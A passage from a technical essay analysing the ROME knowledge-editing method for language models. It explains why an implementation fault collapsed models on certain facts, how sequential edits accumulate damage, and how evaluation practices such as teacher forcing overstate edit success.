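The prefix solves the efficacy problem on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but hardly helps with paraphrases, where the collapse cases still do clearly worse than normal facts. The scoring here seems stricter than in *Rebuilding ROME*, since even normal facts reached a generalization of only 41.88% on GPT-2 XL and 50.00% on GPT-J, although their efficacy was above 96% on both models.

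This protects the model, which matters most in sequential editing, but whether it counts as a repair depends on what the user needs. Someone who edits the fact about France and then types "France is a part of the" will usually not get the new answer. Users can work around this by changing the prompt to suit the edit, but they have to know which subjects need it. The problem would arise less often in a long document or conversation, because other text already comes before the subject.

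These failures also account for some of r-ROME's loss of efficacy in the 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. A sample of that size should contain about 18 collapse cases, which could explain roughly a third of the 48 additional failures.

Using the bare key throughout, as p-ROME does, would make the edit work on the plain prompt. But first-token keys in GPT-2 XL are so similar that an edit written for "France" would probably also affect many other words at the start of a prompt. A fixed start token, used both during and after editing, looks more promising. Llama2-7b already has one, which was enough to protect it from the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, even with the faulty code.

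### The 21 exceptions in Llama2-7b

Editing any of 21 other facts still collapsed Llama2-7b despite the start token. The subjects of these facts are usually names ending in a period, such as "Josiah Quincy, Jr." and "Robert Allan Ltd.", and they are neither single tokens nor first in the input. The denominators were tiny and r-ROME prevented the collapses, so the faulty formula was still the cause. Yang and colleagues could not explain what made these subjects different.

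*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely answer. It reports massive activations in Llama2-7b at the starting token and at the first period or line break in the text, but in GPT-2 only at the starting token. When nothing comes before the subject "Josiah Quincy, Jr.", its last token is the first period, so the bare key should be as unusual as a first-token key. The example prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* all end in a period. After one of these, the subject's period is no longer the first, so its key should be normal. The two keys would then differ for much the same reason as they do for "France" in GPT-2 XL.

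This explanation is inferred from separate studies, and one result counts against it. Under this explanation, adding a prefix at test time should have made the corrected edits work on Llama2-7b, but efficacy fell from 18.65% to 12.70%. The explanation is consistent with that result only if the test prefixes contained no period.

Editing Mistral-7B would further test this explanation. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first period, but that these disappear when the text begins with a start token. If the explanation is right, the released code should edit these 21 facts in Mistral-7B without breaking it, as long as the start token is there.

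### Why zsRE caused no collapses

*Rebuilding ROME* lists three differences between CounterFact and the question-answering dataset zsRE. Two of them concern the new answer's probability and length. The answer affects only the numerator, because the denominator contains only the two keys and C, so neither difference can make the denominator small.

The remaining explanation is the form of the prompt. A question usually opens with a word such as "who" or "what", so the subject comes later and its bare key is normal. None of the studies of these collapses tested this explanation, but it follows from the first-token account. A simple test would be to rewrite zsRE questions about one-token subjects as sentences that open with the subject, then use them to edit a model with the released code.

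## What the correction changed and what it left unsolved, 2024 to 2026

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli released r-ROME in their own repository, but many researchers run ROME through EasyEdit, a free toolkit that offers more than a dozen editing methods through one interface. In spring 2024, Akshat Gupta posted a request to its maintainers, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. They agreed but were busy with a conference deadline, so Gupta's group submitted the code. A maintainer then promised to work on it after 22 May.

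EasyEdit's front page listed r-ROME as a supported method by about May 2024. The earliest copy of the page that lists it includes a news item from 24 April but not the next one, from 3 June. By the autumn, the copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms also linked to the r-ROME repository.

EasyEdit's maintainers added r-ROME alongside ROME, and the toolkit still offered both as separate options in 2026. Its developers at zjunlp put a copy on Hugging Face around May 2024, and the plain ROME option in that copy has the original fault, because compute_u averages the key over prefixes while compute_v reads it from the bare prompt. In November 2024 the maintainers announced that they had fixed "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT. They did not mention the two keys, and results from 2026 suggest that the mismatch remained.

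### The same collapses in 2026

In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested whether a second edit can undo a first one. For each of 1,000 CounterFact facts, they used EasyEdit's ROME to write the false answer into a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, then made a second edit to restore the original answer. At each stage they measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences, using the February 2024 scan's threshold for collapse.

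Four edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, and the same four collapsed GPT-J. The table gives perplexities averaged over the two models:

| Prompt | Edit | After the edit | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is a twin city of | Warsaw → Istanbul | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| Arthur is located in | Illinois → California | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |
| Moscow is a twin city of | Amsterdam → Miami | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
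| Bay, which is located in | Philippines → Italy | 19,300 | 124,000 |

Geographic relations are unlikely to be the cause. The words after "Chicago" cannot influence its key, so any edit whose prompt opens with "Chicago" would have the same denominator, whatever the relation. Caddeo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that geographic relations are the cause, because many facts share the same places and a change to one fact could spread to others.

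All four prompts open with a one-word subject, the pattern that Yang and colleagues found in 2024. The number of collapses also fits the rates from the February 2024 scan, at which 1,000 facts should include 3.5 that break GPT-2 XL and 3.9 that break GPT-J. Caddeo and colleagues do not mention r-ROME, state their version of EasyEdit or report any denominators, so this diagnosis is an inference, but repeating the four edits with r-ROME would check it.

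The old formula also explains why the second edit failed to repair the models. ROME changes only W, and the keys come from earlier in the network, so both edits have the same keys if they use the same prefixes. Write u for C⁻¹k_avg and v′ for the value that the second edit writes. The first edit makes the layer's output for the bare key exactly v, so the second adds (v′ − v)uᵀ / (uᵀk_bare). The two updates together come to

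(v′ − Wk_bare)uᵀ / (uᵀk_bare).

They would cancel only if v′ equaled the original output, Wk_bare. But the method finds v′ by a new optimization, which stops at any vector that produces the right answer. The tiny denominator magnifies any remaining difference, and depending on how large that difference is, the model ends up somewhat better or even worse than before.

Again, none of this showed up in the usual measures. On GPT-2 XL, efficacy after the first edit was 100% and the combined Score was 89.65, slightly above ROME's score in 2022. The median edit raised perplexity by less than 0.01%.

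MEMIT caused no collapses in the same study, and its largest increase in perplexity after editing was about 0.2%. It avoids collapse because the denominator in its formula, which is λ + kᵀC⁻¹k for a single edit to one layer, cannot approach zero. The product kᵀC⁻¹k cannot be negative because the same key appears on both sides, and Caddeo and colleagues set the constant λ to 15,000 or 20,000.

### The odds of meeting a harmful fact

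For anyone who made many edits in a row with the released code, the collapse rate per fact matters less than the chance of meeting at least one harmful fact. If a share p of the facts are harmful and a researcher draws n of them at random, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-2 XL, p is 77 in 21,919. The table applies the formula to the February 2024 counts and adds the length at which half of all sequences would have met a harmful fact:

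| Model | Harmful facts | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | 197 edits |
| GPT-J | 85 | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% | 178 edits |
| Llama2-7b | 21 | 9% | 62% | 99% | 723 edits |

The calculation assumes independent draws and a fixed list of harmful facts, although earlier edits might change the list slightly. The first harmful fact should appear within about 100 to 1,000 edits in about two-thirds of random sequences, which agrees well with the January 2024 study, where GPT-2 XL and GPT-J broke down after about that many edits.

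Sequential tests of the original ROME code on CounterFact partly measured its implementation fault. The number of edits a model could take before breaking depended heavily on the order of the facts, so two researchers could shuffle the same dataset and get very different results. If a new editor works for longer than "ROME" over 1,000 edits to GPT-J, some or all of its advantage may come from the original code's use of two different keys. A fair comparison needs r-ROME, or at least a check that no single edit caused the baseline's failure.

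The fault is much less likely to distort averages over separate edits, because collapses are rare. It is even less likely to distort tests on zsRE, where Yang and colleagues found no collapses. For example, it should have little effect on EasyEdit's published zsRE results for ROME on Llama-2-7B, in which 92.45% of edits succeeded.

### Studies that used ROME for other purposes

Researchers also use ROME in work that has little to do with updating facts. *Rebuilding ROME* cites three examples. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) is about unlearning, the removal of information from a trained model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023) and *Patchscope* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) are about interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

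A study can appear in that list even if the fault did not change its findings. The first question is whether the researchers made any ROME edits. Work in this area often borrows the CounterFact prompts, or the noise experiments that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, and neither involves the update formula. If the researchers did make edits, one would need to know which code produced them, whether they accumulated in one model, and how many prompts began with a one-token subject.

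Unlearning needs an additional check. A test that only looks for the deleted answer would count a collapse as a successful deletion, because a model that can only repeat one word no longer reveals the secret. Measuring perplexity or the size of the update matrix after each deletion would expose such cases. In interpretability, the risk is greatest when an argument depends on a few example edits, because a single oversized update could distort the internal states the researchers are studying. The same update would hardly show in an average over thousands of edits.

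### Why models still get worse under r-ROME

Under r-ROME, updates still grow and task performance still declines over many edits, which its creators call an inherent limitation of ROME. In their results for 5,000 edits to GPT-J, sequential editing also weakened the edits more than the efficacy score shows. Efficacy was only about two points lower for sequential edits than for separate ones, but the new answer's average lead in probability over the old one fell from 97.8 percentage points to 72.1. On paraphrases, that lead fell from 70.9 points to 55.0.

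Part of the reason lies in the derivation. ROME estimates C only once, before any editing, so a fact written by an earlier edit gets no special protection. Suppose one edit has stored a fact under the key k₁ and the next has the key k₂ and the value v₂. With W now standing for the matrix after the first edit, the second edit shifts the output for k₁ by

(v₂ − Wk₂) × (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂).

The fraction is usually small, but the shifts add up. If each of 5,000 later edits shifted the output for k₁ by 1% of a full correction, in random directions, the total shift would be about √5,000 × 1%, or 71% of a full correction. If they all pointed the same way, it would be 50 full corrections. Shifts also accumulate in the outputs for everything the model knew before editing, which may be why locality falls so much in long sequences of edits.

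The updates may also grow because of how the code limits them. In compute_v, the cap on changes to v scales with the length of the layer's current output, and Caddeo and colleagues set it at four times that length. If earlier edits have made the output longer, the cap rises and the next edit can be larger still, although *Rebuilding ROME* does not test this.

Gupta and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. They found that methods like ROME make the edited matrix grow out of proportion to the rest of the network. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a layer with a much larger output can outweigh the others. This helps the model produce each new fact but reduces the influence of the other layers. The team also found that the optimization overfits, pushing the new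 answer's probability higher than it needs to be. Their editor, ENCORE, stops the optimization early and limits the matrix's growth. With it they made 10,000 sequential edits without a loss of performance on other tasks.

Other editors restrict the update itself. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma et al., 2024) introduced PRUNE, which is based on the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. When this number is high, small changes in the input can cause disproportionate changes in the output. Accumulated edits raise the number, and PRUNE counters this by shrinking the largest singular values of the accumulated update.

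AlphaEdit, which EasyEdit added in October 2024, instead looks for directions that the stored keys hardly use. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P chosen so that PK is approximately zero, where K again holds the stored keys. Then

(W + ΔP)K ≈ WK,

and the layer's output for the old keys stays almost the same, however large Δ is. The protection has a price, since the new fact must fit into the part of its key that the projection leaves. If the new key lies mostly in directions that old keys use, an exact edit needs a larger Δ. A projection would not have been a substitute for the r-ROME correction either, because a denominator that mixes two keys can still approach zero after both have been projected.

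UltraEdit, a more recent method, updates its statistics as edits arrive, whereas ROME relies on a single estimate of C. According to EasyEdit's June 2025 announcement, UltraEdit makes 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes and remains stable over millions of edits. Some other methods avoid the build-up by leaving the original weights unchanged. *Rebuilding ROME* cites SERAC, which stores its edits in an external memory, as an example.

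### Tests that make edits look better than they are

An edited model may not give the new answer in normal use, even with correct code and a stable editor. The reported success of an edit also depends heavily on the test. EasyEdit publishes two tables with results labeled zsRE for ROME on Llama-2-7B. Locality is 99.63 in one and 53.67 in the other, which uses a reorganized and extended collection of datasets. The method and model are the same, so the test questions and scoring probably account for most of the gap.

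The scoring gives partial credit for each token. In EasyEdit's example, a model answers an unrelated question with three tokens, and the edit changes the last one. The locality score is still 66.67, although the answer is different. If the three tokens were a day, month and year, an answer with the wrong year would get the same score.

A greater problem is teacher forcing, a training procedure that many researchers also used for testing. In normal use, a model writes an answer one token at a time and has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token after being given the correct answer up to that point. For example, one edit in EasyEdit's instructions changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended to the University of Michigan. A model that would begin its answer with "Illinois" gets the first token wrong, but the test then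 supplies "University", and almost any model will continue with "of". The test also stops at the end of the expected answer, so it never penalizes a model for continuing with nonsense or contradicting itself in the next sentence.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called QAEdit from widely used question-answering datasets. They tested edited models under conditions closer to normal use, without teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer as it generates. Single edits succeeded in only 38.5% of cases, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and the researchers identified teacher forcing as the most serious cause of the difference. In sequential editing, current methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

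EasyEdit's maintainers added this evaluation in March 2025, with help from Yang, and described it as closer to real-world requirements. They also kept the older token-by-token scoring, so a success rate from the toolkit means little unless the researchers state which method they used.

Teacher forcing has less effect on the CounterFact results for ROME and r-ROME, because most of the new answers there are a single token, so the model is not shown any earlier part of the answer. But efficacy on CounterFact only compares the new answer with the old one, which is an even easier test. After 5,000 edits with r-ROME, the new answer's average lead had fallen to 72.1 points, so the share of edits that GPT-J would reproduce correctly when generating text freely could be a good deal lower than the 97.92% efficacy.
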